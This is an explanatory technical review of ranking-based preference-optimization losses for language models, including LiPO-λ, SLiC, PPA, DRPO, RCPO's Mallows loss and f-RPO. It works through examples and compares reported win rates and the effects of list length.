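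Grading responses one at a time keeps their order from affecting the scores, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a judge's rubric still affected them. Ranking the responses by their scores under two orders of the criteria gave different top responses for 15% to 41% of prompts. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 to 0.85, so roughly 8% to 18% of pairs switched places. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias, the top response changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

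One way to handle unstable judges is to merge several of their rankings, as OpenAssistant did with its volunteers' rankings. *RewardAnything* (2025) looks for the longest ordering that at least a set number of AI judges share and leaves out the responses they disagree about. If the three volunteers in the cycle were AI judges and two had to agree, the longest shared ordering would contain only two responses. A tie-break would still be needed to choose between A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, but two of the three judges would agree with any of these.

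## LiPO: ranking losses borrowed from search engines

Search engines also have to learn an order from examples, and engineers have compared losses for this since the early 2000s, in a field called learning to rank. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper published at the NAACL conference in 2025, matched the losses used for language models to these older ones and tested seven of them on the same ranked responses. It compared a pairwise loss with a Plackett-Luce loss on identical rankings, a comparison that the work on InstructGPT, DPO and Starling had not made.

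### From documents to responses

A search engine has to put the documents most relevant to a query first. Its ranking model is trained on queries, each with several documents labeled by relevance. The model scores each document, and training adjusts the scores so that sorting by them agrees with the labels. The simplest losses, called pointwise, compare each document's score only with its own label. Pairwise and listwise losses compare documents with one another.

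In LiPO, short for listwise preference optimization, the prompt takes the place of the query and the responses take the place of the documents. The score is DPO's implicit reward. Seen this way, most methods for training on ranked responses use a loss that search engineers already knew:

| Method for language models | Ranking loss | Earlier version for search |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | Pairwise logistic | RankNet, 2005 |
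| SLiC | Pairwise hinge | RankSVM, 2002 |
| DPO on whole rankings, PRO | List MLE (Plackett-Luce) | ListMLE, 2008 |
| NCE | Softmax | ListNet, 2007 |
| LiPO-λ | LambdaLoss | LambdaRank, 2006 |

The table matches the losses only in form. Liu and colleagues' version of list MLE leaves out PRO's score, temperature and SFT term, so the results they label "PRO" are for the Plackett-Luce form of DPO.

The analogy is also limited because a search engine only has to order existing documents, while a language model has to write a new response, and learning to order responses better doesn't guarantee that it will write better ones. A loss that works well in search may be worth trying, but only experiments on language models can show whether it works for them.

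### SLiC: a margin and a tournament

SLiC was one of the methods that LiPO built on, and several of the same researchers worked on both. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on pairs with the loss

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_ref | x)

The first part is a hinge loss like RRHF's, but with a margin δ, set to 1. Suppose the Moon responses A and D have total log-probabilities of −48 and −44. The hinge loss is then 5, and it stays above zero until A leads D by 1. The second part is an SFT term for a good response y_ref, either human-written or the best of the model's own. This term keeps the policy near its starting point without a reference model in memory.

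To get training pairs, the researchers had a 770-million-parameter model write eight summaries of each Reddit post. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model then ran a knockout tournament, picking the better of two summaries in each match. Eight summaries can form 28 pairs, but training used only the seven pairs matched in the tournament.

Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF model in 66% of comparisons. The SLiC summaries were slightly longer (37 words versus 33), and after controlling for length, the two models were about equal. That is still a good result for a much smaller policy, though SLiC relied on a ranking model nearly twice the size of OpenAI's reward model.

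Another test measured what the losing summaries contributed. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on only the winner of each tournament, then asked raters to choose among four summaries of each of 100 posts. The raters chose SLiC's summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and the winners-only model's 5%.

### What pairs and orders leave out

Liu and colleagues criticized pairwise losses for ignoring the rest of the list. They also criticized nearly all earlier methods, including listwise ones, for using only the order of the responses and not the size of the gaps between them. These methods treat a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as a list with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, even though the order of the second list is nearly random.

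Labels lose the most information when a model supplies them. People judging similar pairs would sometimes disagree, but a ranking model that gives one response a 51% chance of winning always labels that response the winner.

The criticism about gaps doesn't apply to PRO as published, because its temperature multiplies scores by reward gaps. If all three responses have a mean log-probability of −1.1 and the labels serve as rewards, PRO's first contrast pushes up the best response with a strength of 0.72 for the first list and 0.01 for the second.

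### Weighting pairs by gap and place

LiPO-λ uses the DPO loss on every pair in the list and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

L = Σ Δ(i, j) × log(1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

Here s is the implicit reward, and the sum runs over all pairs in which response i has a higher label than response j. The weight is

Δ(i, j) = |gain(i) − gain(j)| × |1/log(1 + place(i)) − 1/log(1 + place(j))|

The gain is 2^label − 1, so it grows with quality. The place is the response's current rank by implicit reward.

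This weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of the quality of search results. DCG divides each document's gain by the logarithm of one plus its rank, then adds up these values, so a good document counts for more near the top. A pair's weight is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places.

Suppose the Moon responses A, B, C and D have labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and their implicit rewards currently put them in the order B, D, A, C. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

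| Pair | Gain difference | Discount difference | Weight | Current order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.17 | Wrong |
| A ≻ C | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Right |
| A ≻ D | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| B ≻ C | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.09 | Right |
| B ≻ D | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.29 | Right |
| C ≻ D | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Wrong |

The pair B and D has the largest weight, even though it is already in the right order, because a swap would put the false answer first. A and C differ greatly in quality, but their pair has little weight because they are in the last two places, where the discount hardly changes. The weights make the loss listwise because, if another response moves up the list, the weights of all the pairs it displaces change.

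When the implicit rewards are still close together, the net pushes, in multiples of β, are +0.18 on A, +0.10 on B, almost nothing on C and −0.29 on D. The proportions are nearly the same as in the first update of Plackett-Luce DPO. The two losses differ more when labels are close. For the list with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, LiPO-λ's weights are roughly a fiftieth of those for the widely spaced list. Unlike PRO's temperature, the weight is outside the exponential, so a larger label gap always makes the push stronger.

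### Seven losses on the same rankings

Liu and colleagues used the same model sizes as the SLiC experiments. A 770-million-parameter policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared every pair. Each response's label was its average probability of winning these comparisons. The pairwise losses used all 28 pairs, which worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

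The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained model's responses to those in the dataset. One judge was the ranking model that supplied the labels, and the other was Google's PaLM 2.

| Loss | Reddit, ranking model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | HH, ranking model | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise, sigmoid | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
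| Softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| List MLE (Plackett-Luce DPO) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than the pairwise logistic loss on the same rankings, and on HH it did slightly worse. This is evidence against the idea that DPO falls short because pairs ignore the rest of the list. Theory had predicted only a small advantage from fitting whole rankings.

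The pointwise losses probably failed because they require the implicit reward to match the label, but the implicit reward omits a constant that cancels only when responses are compared. All the labels are positive, while every implicit reward starts at zero, so the squared-error loss starts by raising even the worst response's reward. The softmax loss has a different weakness. It is lowest when the exponentials of the scores are proportional to the labels, so A would need to lead B by only 0.25. Liu and colleagues note that it suits data with few positive labels, such as clicks on search results.

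LiPO-λ had the highest win rate in every column. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it led DPO by 3.1 points on HH, well outside the margins of error of about one point. Its lead on Reddit was 1.2 points, close to that margin. Replacing either part of the weight with a constant lowered the win rates, so both the gaps and the places seemed to matter.

Human raters saw a larger difference on Reddit. They chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO's and 16% for Plackett-Luce DPO's. On HH the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The advantage shrank when the policy had 11 billion parameters. Raters chose LiPO-λ's Reddit summaries 27% of the time and DPO's 25%, and LiPO-λ led by only 1.0 point on HH with PaLM 2 as the judge. The larger policy raised DPO's win rate by 15 points on Reddit and 24 on HH, far more than any change of loss did.

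The third dataset was OpenAssistant, with 2,600 training prompts that each had exactly three ranked replies. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ's responses won on 27.1% of test prompts, DPO's on 25.5% and Plackett-Luce DPO's on 23.5%. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two and a half prompts, counting ties as half. The human rankings also don't record how much better one reply was than another. The label formula turns every ranking of three into 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so any advantage LiPO-λ has on this dataset must come from how it weights positions.

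Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the lists on the Reddit data. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. Longer lists take more computation, because the number of comparisons the ranking model makes grows with the square of the length.

The weights can also be applied to rankings that no judge produced. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 preference pairs from English into each of five languages. For a Korean prompt, they ranked the good Korean response first, then the good English one, the bad Korean one and the bad English one, and trained on all four with a LambdaLoss weight and an SFT term. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate against the SFT model was 68.5% in Korean, compared with 65.0% for DPO, and 53.9% in Bengali, compared with 34.8%. DPO trained on the same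 responses but never compared them across languages. The extra comparisons may therefore explain the gains better than the weights do, especially since the gains persisted under different weighting formulas.

### Training on the ranking metric itself

LiPO-λ uses DCG only to set the weights. Two other groups tried to use the metric itself as the loss, in the form of normalized DCG (NDCG), which divides DCG by its highest possible value. For the Moon responses, the perfect order has an NDCG of 1, the order B, D, A, C has 0.86, and even the reverse order D, C, B, A has 0.70, so the metric covers a narrow range in short lists.

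NDCG can't serve as a loss directly. It stays constant while the scores change and then jumps when two responses swap places, so it gives training no direction to follow. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, smoothed out the jumps. Their method, PPA, first appeared as *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024). It calculates the loss in four steps:

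1. From the implicit rewards, estimate the probability that each response takes each place.
2. Rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one for every response and every place.
3. Calculate the expected gain at each place.
4. Discount the gains, add them up, divide by the highest possible total and reverse the sign.

With two responses and the paper's usual settings, the probability that response i comes first is σ(s(i) − s(j)), the same as in DPO. The loss then works out to −Δ(i, j) × σ(s(i) − s(j)), apart from a constant and the division by the highest possible DCG. PPA therefore uses LiPO-λ's weight but drops DPO's logarithm. As a result, PPA's gradient shrinks as a pair moves far from a tie in either direction, whereas DPO's is largest for badly misordered pairs. *FocalPO* had likewise found that giving misordered pairs less weight improved DPO.

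Zhao, Wang and Yin built lists of eight responses, scored them with a reward model, and trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B on the lists. The table shows each trained model's average win rate against its SFT model on four measures, two judged by reward models and two by GPT-4.

| Loss | Pairs used | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 1 | 57.09% | 67.38% |
| DPO, best against each other response | 7 | 58.10% | 79.23% |
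| DPO, all pairs | 28 | 58.68% | 78.25% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | Whole order | 58.24% | 79.35% |
| LiPO-λ | 28, weighted | 58.84% | 80.71% |
| PPA | Whole order | 60.17% | 80.85% |

For Mistral-7B, going from one pair to seven raised the win rate by almost 12 points, but going from seven to all 28 pairs didn't raise it further. Zhao, Wang and Yin concluded that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons among them. Training took between 11 and 13 hours with eight responses, compared with three and a half with two.

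They also varied the length of the lists. The RRHF and PRO experiments had changed the top response along with the length, but here every list for a prompt contained the same best and worst responses, and longer lists added responses ranked between them. The table shows Qwen2-0.5B's win rate according to a reward model that had not supplied the labels.

| Loss | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 6 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
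| DPO, all pairs | 60.75% | 63.26% | 63.03% | 63.82% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 60.14% | 63.57% | 62.78% | 63.03% |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85% | 61.10% | 62.09% | 62.30% |
| PPA | 61.94% | 62.91% | 64.02% | 64.25% |

All four losses did better with eight responses than with two, so the middle-ranked responses were useful even though the best one stayed the same. For DPO, nearly all of the gain came from the first two added responses. LiPO-λ again improved at every step but finished behind DPO on all pairs. At a lower β, its win rate dropped when the number of responses rose from six to eight, so its steady improvement in the Google experiments may depend on the settings.

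With two responses, DPO and Plackett-Luce DPO are the same loss, yet their win rates differ by 0.6 points. PPA's lead over DPO with eight responses is smaller than that, at 0.4 points. PPA had a larger lead when GPT-4 compared the responses, winning 61.6% to DPO's 57.2% for Qwen2-0.5B and 87.5% to 82.8% for Mistral-7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, PPA was ahead on three measures but behind on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, at 60.2% to 61.6%.

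Human raters preferred PPA's responses to DPO's 55% of the time and to LiPO-λ's 54% of the time. They judged 300 pairs across three matchups, or about 100 per matchup, so results like these would be common even if the true rate were 50%.

Making PPA's smoothed version of NDCG more accurate tended to make the models worse, so PPA's benefit doesn't seem to come from following NDCG closely. The researchers suggest that many of the responses were about equally good, so enforcing a strict order made good text less probable. A sharper approximation also brings back the flat stretches where the gradient is close to zero.

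They also found that PPA corrected more misordered pairs than DPO did, and offered a proof that it should. The proof assumes that training on NDCG moves a pair in the right direction at least as often as DPO does, and that the log-probability ratios are normally distributed. It therefore explains little about why the corrections happened.

### A new score along with the new loss

*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduced the other method, DRPO. A revised version of the paper is titled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2025). DRPO smooths NDCG with a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons between neighbors in the list. Instead of either swapping two neighbors or leaving them alone, as an ordinary sorting network does, DRPO's network swaps them partially, depending on the difference between their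 scores, so small changes in the scores always have some effect.

DRPO also replaces the implicit reward. It scores each response by its mean log-probability, as in RRHF and PRO, plus a margin that grows with each place down the judge's ranking. The best response must overcome this margin to rank first, much as in BRIO. A further term adjusts the margins according to the average log-probability of earlier responses with the same rank.

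The 2024 paper reports tests on HH with lists of eight responses ranked by a reward model. The table gives the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one marked as preferred in the dataset.

| Training | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.3% | 37.4% |
| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 35.7% | 55.1% |
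| PRO | 28.4% | 37.6% |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| DRPO | 42.8% | 69.1% |

Training DPO on all pairs instead of one raised its win rate by 5.6 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. DRPO beat all-pairs DPO by a further 8.9 and 12.9 points, though the margins of error reach about five points for some entries. PRO did much worse here than in its own paper and barely improved on SFT for the larger model.

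Only part of DRPO's lead came from the ranking metric. When the ordinary implicit reward replaced the new score, the smaller model's win rate fell from 42.8% to 38.3%, about halfway to the rate for DPO trained on all pairs. The new score also raised the win rate of PiRank, an older smoothed ranking loss, from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost level with DRPO, and that of DPO on single pairs by three percentage points. DRPO was already ahead of DPO with lists of two responses, where the ranking consists of a single pair.

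The exact discount made little difference. Dividing gains by a response's place in the ranking, instead of by a logarithm, gave 43.4%, and dividing by the square of the place gave 40.4%. Search engines discount lower results because people look at the first few and skip the rest. A chatbot's user usually sees a single response, so there was no strong reason to expect the logarithm to work best.

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO reached 15.1%, LiPO-λ 25.3% and DRPO 26.5%. All three scored 7.3 or 7.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The comparison doesn't include DPO trained on all six pairs of responses, so it can't show how much of the ten-point gap between DPO and LiPO-λ came from LiPO-λ's weights and how much from the two extra responses.

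## RCPO and f-RPO: how much of a ranking to use

Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), which Tang and Feng presented at ICLR in 2026, lets trainers decide how much of a ranking to use. It accepts a single best response, the top few in order, or a full ranking. This can help when a judge easily picks the best of five responses but has to guess at the order of the last three. RCPO treats the feedback as the judge's choice from the list and trains the policy to make that choice as probable as possible.

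DPO already does this for lists of two, by putting its implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model. RCPO can use the same reward in other choice models, and Tang and Feng tested two. One is multinomial logit, a standard model in economics, which is the same as Plackett-Luce when applied to rankings. To train on only the top few places, RCPO keeps the first few factors of the Plackett-Luce probability. If the implicit rewards of the Moon responses are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the loss is 0.50 for A's first place alone, 1.05 for the top two places and 1.25 for the full ranking.

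### Near-copies in the list

Multinomial logit relies on Luce's choice axiom, which fails for the red and blue buses. The axiom is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because under it the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with text. Half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so people split evenly between the answers "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added to the list, the model predicts a third for each answer, but half the people would still choose "dog" and the rest would split between "cat" and "feline".

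Such vote splitting can make a reward model favor what the minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each list contains two short answers and one long one. Each short answer gets 30% of the choices, and the long one gets 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the long answer higher, so a policy trained on its scores would write long answers.

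Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this happens to both RLHF and DPO whenever support for the majority's kind of response is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how often the starting model writes that kind. If it does so 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% for lists of three, 66% for lists of four and close to 80% for very long lists. For lists of two, the threshold is always 50%, so the majority wins. With longer lists, a model that already writes mostly what the majority prefers therefore needs a larger majority to keep doing so.

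The proof covers judges who pick only their favorite. If they rank all three answers, people who prefer short answers put both short ones above the long one, which provides the missing information. The table extends the example to two losses that use the full ranking. The true odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a score advantage of 0.41 for short answers.

| Loss | Score advantage of a short answer |
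|---|---|
| Favorite only | −0.29 |
| Plackett-Luce on the full ranking | +0.69 |
| Pairwise loss on all three pairs | +0.41 |

Plackett-Luce now favors the right kind of answer but exaggerates its lead. It would favor short answers even if only 45% of people preferred them, because the list contains two of them. The pairwise loss gets the lead exactly right, since adding a near-copy doesn't change how often a short answer beats a long one. Plackett-Luce's theoretical advantage over pairs holds only when judges follow its model, which these judges don't do.

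Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, using many responses to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 mostly gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, and was told to favor informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30% of the time. When each training list had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the judges' choice in about 70% of test pairs. When each list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers still won about 70% of the choices between them, but each won only about 23%, compared with 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. Xu and colleagues made the lists uneven on purpose, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is in ordinary data.

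Methods that use the policy's own probability as the score can have a similar problem even with pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can word in ten ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in a hundred ways. Training may make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other, but the ten wordings together get only 13% of the probability. Xu and colleagues prove that SLiC can fail this way, and they expect it to favor long responses, which can be worded in more ways. DPO avoids the problem with pairs because it measures each response's probability relative to the reference model. Like SLiC, RRHF and PRO have no reference model, but they divide their scores by the number of tokens, so the proof doesn't cover them.

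*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) examines the trained policy. In a simulation with two options, R and B, RLHF produced a policy that almost always chose B, which the majority preferred. Adding a third option made the RLHF policy almost always choose R instead. A maximal lottery is a mix of responses that no other mix beats by majority vote, as in Nash learning from human feedback. It chose B in both cases. The paper says RLHF violates IIA, while Xu and colleagues say RLHF assumes it. These statements are compatible because the paper is describing the policy's final choice between R and B, and Xu and colleagues are describing the odds in the model of the judges.

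### A choice model based on order

Tang and Feng's other choice model belongs to a family named after the statistician Colin Mallows. It assumes that there is one central ranking and that judges' rankings scatter around it. A ranking's probability is proportional to φ raised to the power of its distance from the central ranking, where φ lies between 0 and 1. A small φ means that judges mostly agree. Most ways of measuring the distance make it hard to calculate how often judges would choose a given response from a list. Tang and Feng use one that gives a simple formula:

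P(i is chosen) = φ^d(i) / (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(K−1))

Here d(i) is the number of responses on the list that rank above i in the central ranking. The table compares the two models on the Moon responses, using the reward scores for the logit model and φ = 0.5 for the Mallows model.

| Response | Chance of being chosen, logit | Chance of being chosen, Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.27 |
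| C | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Under the Mallows model, the better response in any pair wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), here 67%, no matter how much better it is. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring the size of this difference makes the model more robust to noisy feedback.

The Mallows model doesn't assume IIA, since a response ranked between two others changes the odds between them. But it doesn't solve the problem of near-copies either. When φ is close to 1, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" still reduces the share of "dog" from a half to about a third.

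As a loss, the negative logarithm of the formula counts how many responses have a higher implicit reward than the judge's favorite, and multiplies the count by −log φ. Like NDCG, a count changes in jumps, so Tang and Feng smooth it with the logistic function:

L = −log φ × Σ σ(r̂(other) − r̂(favorite))

The sum runs over the other responses. After smoothing, the loss again depends on the size of the gaps between implicit rewards, as well as their order. With two responses, this is PPA's loss with a different weight, so its gradient is also largest for pairs that are nearly tied.

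The factor −log φ gives less weight to prompts on which judges disagree. That disagreement can't be measured from data with only one ranking per prompt. Tang and Feng estimate φ from the language model's uncertainty about each next token, which is only an indirect measure of how much the judges disagree.

For the top two of four Moon responses, the loss is

L = −log φ × [3σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A)) + σ(r̂(C) − r̂(B)) + σ(r̂(D) − r̂(B))]

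At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero and each σ has a slope of one quarter. Leaving out the common factors, the pushes are +0.75 on A and −0.25 on each of the others. B loses 0.75 against A and gains a total of 0.50 against C and D, so its net push is −0.25, the same as theirs. The first pushes are therefore identical whether the loss uses only the top place or the full ranking. The order of B, C and D begins to matter only as the implicit rewards move apart. In the logit model it matters from the beginning, since training on the top two places pushes B up by 0.42.

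### Results on Llama 3

For their main experiment, Tang and Feng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and ranked the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. The usual pairwise baselines, such as DPO, trained on the best and worst of the five. One of these baselines, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with the mean log-probability and needs no reference model. Tang and Feng evaluated the models on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

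| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| RRHF | 31.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs from a top-2 ranking | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Logit, single best | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Logit, top 2 | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
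| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top 2 | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows, top 3 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| Mallows, top 4 (full ranking) | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Mallows with the top two places beat DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate, but by only 0.7 points after correction for length, when SimPO was ahead of both. The lead probably shrank because the Mallows model had learned to write longer answers, which AI judges tend to prefer. Its raw win rate was 11 points above its length-controlled one, while DPO's was a point below. Tang and Feng don't report the lengths, but several of their sample answers fit this explanation. For example, when asked for the best deep learning libraries, the Mallows model listed pros and cons for each, unlike the DPO model. Some of the extra detail may be useful, so the length-controlled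 figure could understate the improvement.

Most of the raw gain came from changing the loss rather than from using longer rankings. Switching from DPO to the Mallows loss on the same pairs of best and worst responses raised the win rate by 8.5 points. Adding the other three responses and specifying which response ranked second contributed the remaining 4.3 points.

RRHF did poorly here, but it was probably trained on two responses per prompt like the other baselines, so this isn't a test of RRHF on full rankings. Its AlpacaEval figures and standard errors are identical to SLiC's to two decimal places, although the two methods scored differently on the other tests. This may be a copying error.

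Training DPO on all seven pairs that a top-2 ranking implies made it worse than training on one, whereas extra pairs helped in the LiPO, PPA and DRPO experiments. DPO's worse result may be due more to how the pairs were processed than to pairwise losses in general. Training took 1.5 hours with one pair per prompt and 11.5 hours with seven, which suggests that each pair went through the model as a separate example. InstructGPT's first reward model overfit when pairs were handled this way. RCPO's ranked losses process each response once per pass through the data, and training with them took 3.5 hours.

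Results on other models were mixed. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 54.1% / 47.2% | 26.3% / 30.1% |
| DPO | 58.0% / 56.1% | 23.3% / 19.9% |
| Mallows, top 2 | 55.6% / 59.8% | 29.6% / 37.6% |

With length controlled, DPO was ahead for Gemma, but the Mallows loss kept a lead of 6.3 points over DPO for Mistral, so length can't explain all of its advantage there. The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge of Llama's Arena-Hard answers, DPO scored 25.9%, Mallows with the top two places scored 25.8%, and the Mallows loss on single pairs scored highest, at 27.4%.

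### Why two places beat four

With five responses, the Mallows loss did best on AlpacaEval when it used the top two places. Tang and Feng suggest that judges can pick out the best responses fairly easily but find it harder to order the rest, so the lower places add noise. This is plausible for their data, because all five responses came from the same model and many of the middle ones were probably about equally good. Zhao, Wang and Yin gave a similar explanation for why a more exact version of NDCG made their models worse.

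The evidence for an optimum at two places is weak, though. The raw win rates for one to four places range from 51.1% to 53.0%, with standard errors of 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, three places did slightly better than two. In lists of three, using the top two places, which is the full ranking, did slightly worse on AlpacaEval than using only the best response. For the logit model, top-2 feedback did worse than a single best choice on three of the four measures, although Tang and Feng write that it generally works better. They don't report repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The Mallows loss also gives a reason to expect small differences, since its first update is the same however many places it uses.

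### f-RPO: two distributions from one ranking

In October 2026, Haldar and colleagues introduced f-RPO, which uses every place in the ranking. It treats training as learning to distinguish the distribution of preferred responses from the distribution of less-preferred ones. In a pair, the winner belongs to the first distribution and the loser to the second. In a longer ranking, a response in the middle belongs partly to both, because it ranks above some responses and below others.

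To build the distributions, f-RPO first draws a place i in the ranking, with probability proportional to K − i, and counts the response there as preferred. It then draws a lower place j, with probability proportional to j − i, and counts that response as less preferred. Better responses are therefore drawn more often as preferred, and responses far below them more often as less preferred. For the Moon responses, the weights are:

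| Response | Weight as preferred | Weight as less preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.08 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The "f" in the name refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Each measure gives a different loss. One of the two that worked best, based on reverse KL divergence, is

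L = Σ [w⁺(i) exp(−r̂(i)) + w⁻(i) r̂(i)]

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the two weights in the table and the sum runs over all the responses. In the first update, the push on each response is proportional to the difference in the last column. This is close to the pattern for Plackett-Luce DPO (+0.75, +0.42, −0.08, −1.08), so the methods differ mainly in what happens later. Here the upward push on B shrinks as its implicit reward rises, while the downward push stays the same, and the two balance at a reward of log 4, or about 1.39. In the other successful version, based on total variation, every push fades as the response's reward moves away from zero in either direction.

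How strongly f-RPO raises or lowers a response's probability depends on the response's rank and its own implicit reward, but not on the scores of the other responses. In this respect f-RPO resembles the pointwise losses that did worst in the LiPO experiments, although those losses fit each reward to a fixed label.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the implicit rewards rank the responses by true quality. As with DPO, the policy's probabilities follow the same order only if β is small enough for the rewards to outweigh differences in the reference model's probabilities.

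### More responses or more places

Haldar and colleagues tested how well models learned the order of five responses. They had models of different strengths respond to UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the responses with the same Skywork reward model that Tang and Feng used. They kept only the 2,279 prompts where each response scored clearly above the next, and trained on 1,675 of them. The table shows the average Spearman correlation, on test prompts, between the reward model's ranking and the trained model's mean log-probabilities. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

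| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

All methods trained for the same number of steps, with five runs each. The batch sizes suggest that DPO saw all ten pairs from each list as separate examples. If so, the comparison between pairs and whole rankings is fair, and whole rankings did slightly better. For the smallest model, replacing DPO with its Plackett-Luce form raised the correlation by 0.013, and replacing that form with f-RPO raised it by another 0.052. As in the RCPO experiments, the shape of the loss mattered more than how much of the ranking it used.

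A correlation of 0.165 is still low. The best version of the smallest model gave the highest score to the right response for 29% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Models that ordered responses better also didn't always write better ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reverse KL version ordered responses better than the total variation version, but GPT-4.1-mini preferred its answers to the untrained model's 70% of the time, compared with 81% for the total variation version. The win rate was 56.5% for Plackett-Luce DPO and 58.8% for RCPO's Mallows loss. These win rates weren't corrected for length, and the untrained models were weak baselines that sometimes repeated the same characters until they reached the length limit. Haldar and colleagues didn't include DPO on pairs in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether training on rankings led to better answers than training on pairs.

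Both f-RPO and Plackett-Luce DPO ordered responses better when trained on longer lists. This need not conflict with RCPO's best result, which used only two places, because Haldar and colleagues changed the number of responses, while Tang and Feng kept five responses and changed how many places had an order. When Tang and Feng instead changed the number of responses, with only the best one marked, the Mallows loss's raw win rate rose from 48.7% with two responses to 50.5% with three and 51.2% with five, but its length-controlled win rate hardly changed. In LiPO's experiments, most losses also did better with more than two responses.

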